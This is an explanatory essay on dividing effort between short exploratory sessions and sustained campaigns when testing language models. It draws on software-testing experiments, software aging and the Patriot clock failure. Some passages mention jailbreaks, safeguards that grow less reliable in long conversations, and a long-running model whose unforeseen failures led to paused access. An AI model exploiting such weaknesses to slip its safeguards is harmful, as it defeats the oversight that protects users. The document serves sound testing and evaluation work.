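# Short exploratory sessions and sustained campaigns in testing language models: what each finds and how to divide the effort

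## How short sessions and sustained campaigns differ

Companies that build or use language models test them for failures such as false statements, broken rules, harmful output and unfinished work. In a short exploratory session, one person spends an hour or two with a model, trying something, reading the reply and deciding what to try next. A sustained campaign goes on for days or months, and the testers carry what they learn from each session into the next. Campaigns cost far more, so anyone with a limited budget needs to know what the extra time adds, which depends partly on how the models work.

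### What a reply depends on

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on huge amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. The model takes an input, called the prompt, and generates an output. The system adds a chat window, filters, web access and whatever else the product needs. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is a model that has run inside it. An AI agent is a system that can also use tools to search a database, create files or buy something, and it pursues a goal with little or no human supervision.

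Suppose an online shop puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant is a chatbot if it only answers questions, and an agent if it can also look up orders and pay refunds. An agent's mistake can cost the shop money before anyone reads the conversation.

A turn is one message to the model together with its reply. According to *Context windows*, an Anthropic guide for developers who use Claude models, the input at each turn contains the entire conversation so far plus the new message. So the model's fortieth reply depends on the thirty-nine turns before it, including any mistakes in its earlier replies.

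The context window is the limit on how much text a model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the largest Claude windows hold a million of them. The shop's standing instructions, the results of database searches and any documents the customer uploads all take up room. A bigger window helps only partly, because accuracy and recall get worse as it fills. A five-turn conversation will almost never come near the limit, but when a longer one does, the system may replace the early part with a summary, and some chat programs drop the oldest messages. If a customer mentioned an allergy in the first message, the assistant may then recommend the wrong product two hours later.

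Replies also depend on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the same question can still get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the load on the server, which outside testers can't control. The server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds rounded numbers. A different order gives slightly different sums, and sometimes a different reply.

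A tester who tries a task once and moves on can miss a failure that occurs only in some runs. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The benchmark repeats each task with the same customer request and database, so only the random draws differ. If an agent completes a task in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to pick *k* from all *n*. With 8 successes in 10 runs and *k* = 3, that is 56/120, or 47%. A tester making three tries would therefore see at least one failure about 53% of the time.

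Recent agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks and in none on 77, so a single run could have gone either way on the other 386, about three-quarters of the total. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row averaged 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 47.53%. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports another set of repeated runs, in which 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. The variation was concentrated in some tasks, and the median task's score barely changed between runs, so a tester learns a lot from repeating some tasks and almost nothing from repeating others.

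### The 90-minute session

Software testers have practised short, improvised testing for decades. James Bach (2003), in *Exploratory Testing Explained*, defines exploratory testing as "simultaneous learning, test design, and test execution". The tester uses the result of each test to design the next. Bach compares this to solving a jigsaw puzzle, where nobody would write down every move before looking at the pieces.

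The alternative to exploratory testing is test-case-based testing, in which someone writes the steps and expected results beforehand and the tester follows them. Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, describe the underlying idea that the documents contain the knowledge and running the tests is supposed to be mechanical. In exploratory testing the knowledge is the tester's own, and Itkonen (2011), in *Empirical studies on exploratory software testing*, treats this reliance on personal skill and experience as basic to the approach. Most testing in practice combines the two approaches.

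Bach also says that exploration loses its power when the loop from a result back to a new test is weak, long, slow or expensive. A chatbot replies in seconds, so its tester can learn from dozens of results in a morning, while the tester of an agent that takes two days over a task has to wait that long for each result.

Improvised testing is hard to manage because nobody quite knows afterwards what the testers covered. Bach's brother Jonathan had this problem while leading a test team, and his *Session-Based Test Management* (2000) describes the team's remedy. Testers work in uninterrupted blocks of about 90 minutes, each with a charter, a short written statement of what to test or what problems to look for. One real charter, for a map program, was to analyse the View menu and report areas of potential risk. Among other problems, the tester found that street names failed to appear after quick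 zooming. Testers may leave the charter to follow up something important. After each block, they fill in a report sheet and discuss it with the manager.

Counting these blocks lets a team plan its testing and see how thin the coverage will be. Bach gives the example of a team that can run 200 sessions in four weeks on a product with 25 major areas and two new versions a week. Spread evenly, that is one session per area per version. The team expected each tester to complete three sessions a day, but the average over two months was two.

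Bach's team did not time its sessions strictly. Others set a time box, a limit on testing time that they fix before they start; Itkonen and Mäntylä describe an experiment with a strict limit of 90 minutes. Bach's session is a block of a person's working time. From here on, a session means one unbroken interaction with a model that starts from an empty history, because opening a new conversation wipes the history, which is part of what the tester is testing. A 90-minute time box can hold a single long session or thirty sessions of three minutes each.

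Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the part of an attacker, though some people use the term more loosely. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, covers any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* argues that people apply the term to every sort of AI testing when it should mean one phase of a broader process. The narrower sense is more useful here because an attacker keeps trying to make the system fail, while an ordinary customer usually just wants help. Both red teaming and testing without an attacker can be short or long.

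### Four meanings of "more testing"

Before launch, the shop gives one tester 90 minutes and a charter to explore refunds for late deliveries and look for promises that the shop's policy does not allow. The tester runs thirty sessions of about six turns each. A few replies are clumsy but none breaks the policy, and the assistant goes live for a year.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is an example of the volume that can follow. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* reports that its assistant held 2.3 million conversations in the first month. In OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*, the company's chief executive gives a later figure of about 1.3 million customer errands a month. If the shop handles a tenth of that later load, its assistant will hold about 1.56 million conversations in the year, or about 52,000 for each one the tester tried.

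Some of those conversations will go wrong in ways that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as natural to customer service: wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misread requests. Somebody will then say that the shop should have tested more, which could mean four things.

The tester could run more independent sessions, such as three hundred short conversations instead of thirty, which helps find rare failures. If the assistant quotes a wrong refund in one conversation out of 10,000, thirty sessions have about a 0.3% chance of showing it, while around 156 cases will occur over the year. Each further session adds another chance to see the failure, and programs can run the sessions cheaply if they can also recognise a wrong refund.

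Longer sessions can expose failures that appear only late in a conversation. The assistant might apply the rule on opened goods correctly for fifty turns, then stop applying it during a tangled complaint about three parcels. Three hundred conversations of six turns would all miss this. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The post gives no rates, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how often it occurs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates aimed at the related problem of risk that emerges gradually over time.

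A sustained campaign gives each tester more time to learn. Some failures need no long conversation and would happen every time given the right input, but finding that input takes skill. The obvious cases are jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A person who has studied the assistant for three weeks knows better than a newcomer which refusals are firm and which are shaky. Ten people working 90 minutes each cost the same in wages as one person working fifteen hours, but each of the ten has only 90 minutes to learn. The ten have a different advantage, since Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review of software experiments in which combining testers exposed more faults than combining techniques. Good notes also make up for some of the experience that short sessions lack, and Bach expected his testers to read the notes from earlier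 sessions on the same area before adding to them.

Some failures appear only in larger or more realistic settings. If a warehouse floods, the assistant may promise 9,000 customers a call within the hour when the shop has only four people to make the calls. Each promise looks reasonable on its own, so the failure isn't visible in any single conversation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks problems that arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. A realistic setting matters even without many customers, because a live order database has stale records and half-finished payments that a test copy may lack.

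In practice these dimensions are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which suggests that length contributed to the failures. The setting may also have contributed, since the model was doing real work with real tools, and the report doesn't separate the two effects. OpenAI concluded that tests should resemble actual use both in what the model does and in how long it runs.

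The table sets the four kinds of failure against the four ways of testing more.

| Kind of failure | More sessions | Longer sessions | More hours of learning | Larger or live setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Yes, as the number grows | A little, since each turn is another chance | Sometimes, if testers learn where to look | Yes, through volume |
| History-dependent | No, if every session stops early | Yes | Only if testers use or recreate long histories | Yes, if some users stay long enough |
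| Hard to discover | Seldom | Seldom | Yes | Sometimes, if skilled users turn up |
| Dependent on scale | No | No | Partly, if testers build a good simulation | Yes |

A single failure can belong to more than one row. If the assistant drops the rule on opened goods in one of every thousand conversations that pass turn fifty, the shop needs many long sessions to find the failure.

The shop's 90 minutes of testing can miss a failure by bad luck or by design. One way to tell which is to imagine the shop repeating the same 90 minutes, with equally skilled testers and sessions of the same length. If *p* is the chance that one such session shows the failure, the chance of missing it in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is above zero, this chance approaches zero as *n* grows, so the first tester's miss was bad luck. When *p* is zero, because the fault needs fifty turns and every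 session has six, the miss is by design, and the chance of missing the failure stays at 100% however many sessions the shop runs.

Hard-to-discover failures don't fit this scheme well, because *p* depends on the tester and rises as that person learns. "Bad luck" is also a poor description of missing the one-in-10,000 refund error, because thirty sessions will miss it 99.7% of the time, which the shop could have calculated before testing began.

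## Experiments on time-limited exploratory testing of software

The shop's tester improvised for 90 minutes. Writing the tests out beforehand, testing for another day, or adding a few colleagues might have exposed more failures. Software engineering researchers have compared these choices in controlled experiments, mostly with students, and the main experiments all tested the same text editor.

### Exploring against following test cases

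Juha Itkonen, Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius published the earliest comparison in 2007, and Itkonen's dissertation gives the results in more detail. They recruited 79 students from a software testing course in Helsinki to test jEdit, an open-source text editor, after seeding it with faults in addition to those it already had. The defects in jEdit are ordinary ones, such as adding a stray line break when saving a file or crashing when the user tries to jump to a very large line number.

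Each student tested jEdit in two 90-minute time boxes, exploring one set of features in one and following test cases for a different set in the other. About half the students explored first. The students had written the test cases themselves beforehand, with no time limit, which took seven hours on average.

The students found an average of 7.04 defects each when exploring and 6.37 with test cases. If the approaches were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real. The gap was clearer for false reports, which describe a defect that doesn't exist, repeat an earlier report or make no sense. Students filed an average of 1.03 of these each when exploring and 2.08 with test cases. Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following test cases report every departure from the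 expected result without looking for its cause, so one fault produces several reports. It is a little worrying that this happened to students following their own test cases.

Itkonen and Mäntylä then repeated the experiment without the time limit, with 51 students from the next year's course. The students worked on their own over a few weeks and recorded their own hours, and each approach covered a smaller set of features. They found slightly more defects on average with test cases (6.06) than without (5.47), though chance could again explain the difference. They also again filed more false reports with test cases (2.90) than without (1.84).

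The students spent 4.58 hours exploring, compared with 14.12 hours writing test cases and 5.35 hours running them. Counting all of this time, they found 1.49 defects per hour by exploring and 0.33 with test cases. (These seem to be averages of each student's own rate, which would explain why they differ a little from average defects divided by average hours.) Almost all of the difference came from the time spent writing test cases. Without that time, the rate for test cases rises to 1.32, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

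In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) gave each tester 90 minutes either to explore the software or to write test cases and run them. They ran the experiment four times, once with 46 students and three times in companies, with 24 practitioners in all. The explorers found an average of 8.34 defects each, and the others found 1.83. That gap is about twice the typical spread between testers, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

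The defects that explorers reported were also more serious, with 45% severe or critical, compared with 26% for test cases. The 2007 experiment had not shown such a difference. Afzal and colleagues report averages of 0.77 false reports for explorers and 1.26 for test cases, a difference that could be due to chance. Even this difference is doubtful, because their separate counts for students and practitioners add up to 44 false reports for each approach, while their total for explorers is 27.

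| Experiment | Testers | Time limit | Time spent writing test cases | Defects per tester, exploring / test cases | False reports per tester, exploring / test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 experiment | 79 students | 90 minutes per approach | 7 hours, outside the limit | 7.04 / 6.37 | 1.03 / 2.08 |
| Itkonen and Mäntylä | 51 students | None | 14.12 hours, recorded separately | 5.47 / 6.06 | 1.84 / 2.90 |
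| Afzal and colleagues | 24 practitioners, 46 students | 90 minutes in all | Inside the limit | 8.34 / 1.83 | 0.77 / 1.26 (doubtful) |

The experiments disagree mostly because they treated the time spent writing test cases differently. Afzal and colleagues used one of the two feature sets from 2007, with the same seeded faults, so the results on those features can be compared directly. The 2007 students found 6.28 defects there by exploring and 5.36 with test cases. In the later experiment the test-case figure fell by about 3.5, as expected when people had to fit seven hours of preparation and the testing itself into 90 minutes. The explorers' figure rose by about two, which writing time can't explain. The most likely reason is that the later explorers were better testers. Practitioners averaged 10 defects each when exploring, and the students, whom the researchers had picked from the top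 65% of their course, averaged 7.5.

The two time-limited experiments cover different situations. When test cases already exist, running them for 90 minutes finds about as much as exploring does. A tester who has 90 minutes and no test cases should explore. Neither experiment covers a company that runs the same test cases on every new version, which spreads the work of writing them over many runs.

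Itkonen and Mäntylä also suggest that exploring suffers less than running test cases does under a tight deadline. In their experiment without a time limit, students who spent longer running test cases tended to find more defects (a correlation of 0.45), while time spent exploring was almost uncorrelated with defects found (0.03). The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Exploring did slightly better with a time limit and slightly worse without one, and both differences could be due to chance. The experiment without a time limit was also small, with only a 39% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one it produced.

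### Bolton's criticism of the 2007 design

In DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, Michael Bolton, a testing consultant who teaches exploratory testing, criticised the 2007 experiment. He could have cited its result as evidence for exploratory testing, but he thought the design was too weak to support that conclusion.

The most serious complaint was that the researchers compared 90 minutes of testing with each approach, although the test cases had taken another seven hours to prepare. They mentioned the preparation time only on the eighth of ten pages. With it included, the test-case approach took more than five times as long as the exploratory one. Bolton asked what the exploratory testers could have found with seven more hours.

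Both later experiments count the writing time, so the complaint about omitting it no longer applies to the evidence as a whole. The unlimited experiment also partly answers Bolton's question. Its explorers stopped after less than five hours on average, and those who continued longer found no more defects than the rest. But a good tester may find six defects quickly and stop while a struggling one keeps looking, so the lack of correlation between time and defects across testers doesn't prove that an extra hour is of no use.

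Bolton also objected that 63 of the 79 students had never tested software before, and compared them to novice jugglers, who would drop about as many objects whether they were juggling balls or knives. The experiment by Afzal and colleagues largely answers this objection, because its practitioners had four years of testing experience on average and still did far better by exploring (10 defects each, against 2.6 with test cases). It is less clear whether experience makes someone a better explorer. The median was nine defects for practitioners and six for students, but only 12 practitioners explored, and the difference could be due to chance. Afzal and colleagues also point out that a text editor may be too familiar to show the value of experience, and that practitioners might have made more use of their experience with more time.

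Itkonen and Mäntylä report that the students in their replication had a 90-minute lecture on exploratory testing, and that the original students had the same training. Bolton read the original paper as describing no specific training in exploratory methods. That criticism was only partly right, since the students had some instruction, though a lecture is still far from practice.

The objection that remains unanswered, and that matters most for choosing between short sessions and campaigns, is that these experiments gave testers no chance to return to an area. Exploratory testers normally return to the same area several times, using what they learned early on to decide where to look more closely. The 2007 students had one time box per set of features. Afzal and colleagues deliberately gave each person a single time box so that learning would not confound the comparison between methods. That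 is good experimental practice, but it removes the repeated visits that a sustained campaign is meant to provide.

### Five testers for two hours or one for ten

Mäntylä and Itkonen (2013), in *More testers*, reused the data from the two student experiments to ask how a manager should divide a fixed number of hours. The 79 students from the first year had worked under a time limit, and the 51 from the second had not. All of them had tested the same set of jEdit features. Because each student had worked alone, the researchers could simulate groups by merging the reports of randomly chosen students.

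A tester limited to two hours found 7.58 defects on average, or 3.79 per hour. A tester with no time limit found 11.28 in an average of 9.87 hours, or 1.14 per hour. Five time-limited testers, with ten hours between them, found 19.32 different defects, 71% more than one unlimited tester. Two time-limited testers, with four hours between them, found 12.07, slightly more than one unlimited tester.

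Almost eight more hours of one person's time added 3.7 defects, while two hours from a second person added 4.5. Mäntylä and Itkonen offer several explanations. Different people notice different things, and a deadline may make them work faster. People also stop seeing defects in an area they have examined for hours. The unlimited students may also not have known when to stop, especially as the number of defects they found counted towards their grade.

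The design can't separate these explanations, because the five testers had a deadline and the single tester didn't. Mäntylä and Itkonen discuss an older experiment by Biffl and Halling, in which people inspected requirements documents without a deadline. One reader found 18% of the defects in four hours, and two readers with two hours each together found 16%. One reader with six hours found 21%, and three with two hours each together found 22.5%. Dividing the same total hours among more readers made almost no difference, so the deadline may explain much of the result in the jEdit experiment, although reading a document is also a different task from testing a program.

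The limited testers had another small advantage because they had already spent a time box on other parts of jEdit. The unlimited students worked at home and reported their own hours, which may be too high or too low.

The comparison also leaves out the time spent writing test cases, which is what Bolton complained about. The 9.87 hours roughly equal the time that students in the second year spent exploring and running test cases, without the 14 hours of writing. In the first year, about half the students used test cases on these features, after spending an average of seven hours writing them. Including writing time, the total is about 28 hours for the five limited testers and about 24 for the single unlimited tester. The group still finds more defects per hour, 0.7 against 0.5.

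Someone also has to check the reports, and a group files more of them. Five time-limited testers file about 46 reports for 19 defects. About 38 of these are valid, but 19 of the valid ones repeat a defect that another member has reported. The single tester without a time limit files about 15 reports for 11 defects. If each report takes ten minutes to check, and writing time is again left out, the group's lead shrinks. Its rate falls from 1.93 to about 1.09 defects per hour, while the single tester's falls from 1.14 to about 0.91.

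Duplicates therefore limit how large a group should be. To find the best size, Mäntylä and Itkonen use the F-score, which balances the share of known defects that a group finds against the share of its reports that are valid. For time-limited testers, the score peaks at 17 people if duplicates aren't penalized and at five if they are penalized as much as invalid reports. Duplicates can be useful, though, because they confirm that a defect is real and suggest how many users will run into it.

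### The share of defects a group finds

Mäntylä and Itkonen calculated their averages by simulation, using 10,000 random orders of the testers. A formula explains the shape of the results. Suppose a program has *D* defects, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that one tester finds defect *i* in the time allowed. As with repeated sessions, *n* independent testers all miss it with chance (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*, so at least one of them finds it with chance 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. Adding this up over all the defects gives the number the group should expect to find, and dividing by *D* gives the share:

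share found by *n* testers = (1/*D*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*]

Two time-limited testers found 22% of the known defects, and five found about 36%. Giving every defect the same average chance of being found, instead of summing over each defect's own chance, overestimates both figures. One tester found 13.95% of the defects, so this shortcut predicts 1 − 0.8605², or 26%, for two testers and 53% for five.

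The shortcut fails because some defects are much easier to find than others. A second tester mostly finds the same easy ones again, while the hard ones stay hidden. For two testers, the shortfall is exactly the variance of the chances *p*ᵢ. For the jEdit defects, that is 0.2595 − 0.2218 = 0.0377, which gives a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, large compared with the average of 14.

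Even a crude model of this variation fits the results well. It assumes that a quarter of the defects each have a 47.5% chance of being found by one tester, and the rest a 2.8% chance. These two percentages were not measured but chosen to match the results for one and two testers, and the model also comes close to the results for larger groups.

| Limited testers | Share found in the experiment | Formula, same chance for every defect | Formula, easy and hard defects |
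|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 22% | 26% | 22% |
| 5 | 36% | 53% | 34% |
| 10 | 47% | 78% | 44% |
| 40 | 75% | over 99% | 76% |

(The experimental shares for five or more testers come from the average defect counts, on the same scale as the 7.58 defects that make up 13.95%.)

A group of ten testers finds nearly all the easy defects and about a quarter of the hard ones. Progress is slow after that, and in the experiment a tester added to a group of 40 found only 0.3 new defects. A manager who extrapolates from the first few testers will badly overestimate how many new defects the next thirty will find.

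How much a second tester adds depends on the task. Mäntylä and Itkonen collected 13 sets of results from testing, document reading and usability checks. Adding a second person increased the number of defects found by between 25% and 78%, with an average of about 50%. In one of the testing experiments, a single tester found 56.5% of the defects and a pair found 73.0%. Pairs who used different techniques found only 2.7 percentage points more of the defects than pairs who used the same one.

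The formula assumes that testers don't influence each other. Testers who talk could avoid duplicates, or they could all start looking in the same places. The formula also describes the effect of adding new testers, not of giving the same tester more time. If each further two hours from one tester added as many new defects as two hours from a newcomer, the tester without a time limit would have found about 19 defects in ten hours instead of 11.

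### How testers use what they know

Defect counts show little about what happens during exploration, which was another of Bolton's complaints. Itkonen therefore watched eight professional testers at their own desks during 12 sessions of ordinary work, each one to two and a half hours long. The testers thought aloud while cameras recorded them. Itkonen then analysed every moment when they noticed a failure.

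The testers could use their own knowledge to recognise failures without a written description of the correct result. Some of this knowledge was about what users do with the program, in what order, and what had gone wrong for customers before. Some was about how the system's features affect each other and where it had failed in the past. The rest was general experience with software, which is enough to recognise a crash or a badly laid-out screen. Testers sometimes also used their knowledge to plan tests of a weakness they already suspected.

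Testers found about 20% of the failures by accident, while working on something else. A person exploring is free to follow up such a surprise. Itkonen did not observe a comparison group working from test cases, so the figure can't show that such a group would have missed these failures.

Most of the failures were easy to trigger. Testers could see 8% of them immediately, and another 45% needed a single input or action. A further 33% needed a combination of two or three, and the remaining 14% were unclear. Of the failures that testers recognised from their knowledge of the users' work, 75% needed one input or action. These failures are easy to trigger but hard to recognise without that knowledge. For example, an accountant might spot a wrong tax figure that a professional tester would accept.

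This suggests that people who know the subject can explore usefully after very little training. Itkonen and Mäntylä describe a company that had two days to test a web publishing system before launch. It trained 14 testers, mainly end users, in exploratory testing for two days beforehand. They reported about 150 defects, which stopped the launch, and the developers needed three months to fix the 65 most critical. This is a single success story with no comparison group, but it resembles the short testing by many people that did well in the jEdit data.

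Knowledge of the system, by contrast, plausibly gives long campaigns an advantage, because testers learn how features interact, and where a product has broken before, by working on that product. Of the failures that testers recognised through this knowledge, 42% needed two or three inputs or actions together, compared with 20% of those recognised through knowledge of the users' work. Itkonen did not measure how long knowledge of the system takes to build up. Managers had also recommended these testers for their ability, so an average tester may know less.

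### Limits of the experiments

All of the controlled experiments used jEdit, and Itkonen took part in every one. jEdit also had plenty of defects. In the one feature that Itkonen and Mäntylä measured, they counted about six per thousand lines of code, a density similar to that of commercial software. They warn that their results may not hold where defects are rare. That warning applies to the shop's assistant if it gives a wrong refund only once in 10,000 conversations.

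Most of the faults in jEdit appear whenever the tester takes the right steps, so the chance *p* mainly reflects whether the tester thinks of those steps and notices the result. A language model's replies also depend on chance, which lowers *p* even for a tester who thinks of the right prompt.

No student in these experiments explored for more than 13 hours, even without a time limit. The researchers asked them to test the editor's functions, such as opening files or replacing text. They did not ask anyone to leave jEdit running for days to see whether it slowed down or crashed, although some software faults appear only after long operation.

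A fault that appears only after a week of running has a *p* of zero in a 90-minute time box, so it adds nothing to the sum in the formula. It would also be missing from *D* unless the researchers had planted it, because the known defects include only those they seeded and those somebody reported. Forty time-limited testers found about 75% of these known defects. They may have found a smaller share of all the defects in jEdit, but we can't tell how much smaller from this kind of count.

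## Software faults that appear only after long operation

People close a text editor at the end of the day, so they may never see a fault that takes a week of running to appear. Servers, telephone exchanges and weapons can run for days or months without a break. Engineers use a soak test, also called an endurance test, to look for the faults that such long runs expose. They start the program fresh, give it a steady stream of realistic work for hours or days, and record measurements such as memory use and response time, looking for a crash or a trend that would eventually lead to one.

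### Software aging and restarts

Engineers call this kind of gradual decline software aging. The code stays the same, but the program's state gets worse as it runs. *Analysis of software aging in a Web server* (Grottke, Li and colleagues, 2006) attributes aging to internal errors that accumulate and operating-system resources that run out. In a memory leak, for example, a program takes memory to handle each request and never gives it back. Stale state is another cause, as when a job ends without unlocking its file and no later job can open it. Small rounding errors can also add up.

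Most aging faults involve memory, according to *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020). Languages such as Java reclaim unused memory automatically, but they can't reclaim anything the program still refers to, so a list that keeps growing will eventually fill the memory. Langner and Andrzejak (2013) cite an estimate that aging accounts for about 1% of the malfunctions discovered in large open-source projects, and add that these are among the most costly. The true share may be higher, since short tests miss these faults.

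A restart clears the accumulated state, so Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, proposed stopping a program cleanly before it fails and restarting it immediately. A server can restart at its quietest hour, and a long calculation can resume from a saved checkpoint. The team modelled when planned restarts are worthwhile and reported experience with them at AT&T, including on a system that collected telephone billing data. The fault remains, so aging begins again after each restart. Restarting before every test is normally good practice, but it keeps the tester from seeing the effects of aging.

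Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, ran soak tests on 12 small web services that AI tools had written and that had already passed functional tests. They sent each service a steady load of requests for 48 hours, then checked whether memory use rose over time more consistently than chance would explain. Memory use rose in 11 of the 12, by about 1.3 to 4.4 megabytes an hour. Response times also got worse in some services, though less consistently. Comparable programs written by people showed similar or stronger trends.

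This growth is far from causing a crash. At the fastest rate, memory use would grow by about 210 megabytes in 48 hours and take five months to fill the server's 16 gigabytes. The researchers also measured memory for the whole machine, so some of the growth may be harmless activity by the operating system. A soak test can warn of a failure that would occur long after the test ends, but someone still has to check whether the trend is real and whether it continues.

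### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a rounding error that grew for as long as the system stayed on.

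After the radar detected a possible Scud, the Patriot's computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the range gate, a small area of sky in which to look for it next. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert this count to seconds before using it with the speed. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer had only 24 bits for the number.

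The report gives the total error at various running times. After 100 hours it was 0.3433 seconds, and the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error per tenth was about 0.000000095 seconds. (Cutting off the binary form of 0.1 after 23 places gives the same figure.) The error therefore grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour:

error after *T* hours ≈ 0.0000000954 × 36,000 × *T* seconds

The system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50% or more. Data from Israeli batteries showed a 20% shift after eight hours, or 2.5% an hour. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours. The last column of the table is extrapolated from the same rate.

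| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, a little faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud. At GAO's figure, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so it was far past the limit at either speed.

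In a 90-minute test, the clock error would reach 0.005 seconds and the range gate would move by about 4%. The system would track its target normally, even in a thousand such tests, if the testers rebooted it before each one, because rebooting reset the clock to zero. A tester who measured the gate's position instead of only checking for an interception could in principle have noticed the shift much earlier. The Israeli data came from recorders that captured this kind of detail. American commanders also had portable recorders but decided not to use them because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

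The Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not work out how long a battery could safely run. They assumed nobody else was running one for eight hours at a time, because the Patriot's designers had expected batteries to stay only a few hours at each site. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Rebooting every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the problem.

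### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

A fault can also stay hidden for a long time without any build-up. In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of faults in IBM software, based on the problems customers had while using it. He treated each fault as causing errors at random, at its own rate per hour of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report his finding that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

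One customer can ignore a fault that causes an error about once in 5,000 years of running. But if 10,000 customers run the program day and night, they accumulate 10,000 years of running each year, and the fault causes about two errors a year. If the program has 300 such faults, the supplier will receive about 600 error reports a year, even though each customer sees an error only about once every 17 years.

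Most of the benefit of repairing faults came from removing a small number of frequent ones, which users tended to run into early. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Adams therefore did not conclude that the supplier should look for every fault, and thought it better for a typical customer using mature software to repair most faults after they had caused trouble than to install every available fix in advance. This advice is sensible when an error would waste a few hours of work, but not when it could make an aircraft crash.

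### Rising and constant hazards

The hazard is the chance that a failure first appears in a given hour, if it has not appeared before. Adams's faults have a low, constant hazard, so a program that has run for a year is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. The hazard from software aging rises the longer a program runs. The Patriot is an extreme case, since its clock error could not make it lose track of a Scud until it had run for about 20 hours.

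The difference affects how a tester should divide a fixed amount of time. The table compares three invented faults, for a tester who has 1,000 hours and restarts the program between runs. The first has a constant hazard of one in 10,000 per hour. The second has a hazard of one in a million in the first hour after a restart, which rises by one in a million each hour. The third always appears 20 hours after a restart.

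| How the tester divides 1,000 hours | Chance of seeing the constant-hazard fault | Chance of seeing the rising-hazard fault | Chance of seeing the 20-hour fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 1 hour | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 100 runs of 10 hours | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 runs of 100 hours | 9.5% | 4.9% | 100% |
| 1 run of 1,000 hours | 9.5% | 39% | 100% |

For the constant-hazard fault, only the total number of machine hours matters, so a thousand machines could finish the job in an hour. For the rising-hazard fault, making each run ten times longer multiplies the chance of finding it by five to ten without using more machine hours. Restarts prevent failures only when the hazard rises with running time, and otherwise just interrupt the service.

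Failure records can help distinguish a constant hazard from aging if they include how long the program had been running at each failure. With a constant hazard, the tenth hour after a restart produces as many failures per run as the first. Clock time isn't always the right measure of aging. It was for the Patriot, whose error grew even when the system was idle, but many leaks grow with the number of requests, so testers can sometimes speed up aging by raising the load.

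### How much a clean test record can establish

Even a constant hazard becomes impractical to measure when it is low enough. Civil aircraft have systems that must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how far a long test without failures can support such a claim. They assumed a constant hazard and a tester with no prior knowledge of the program. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is then

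*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

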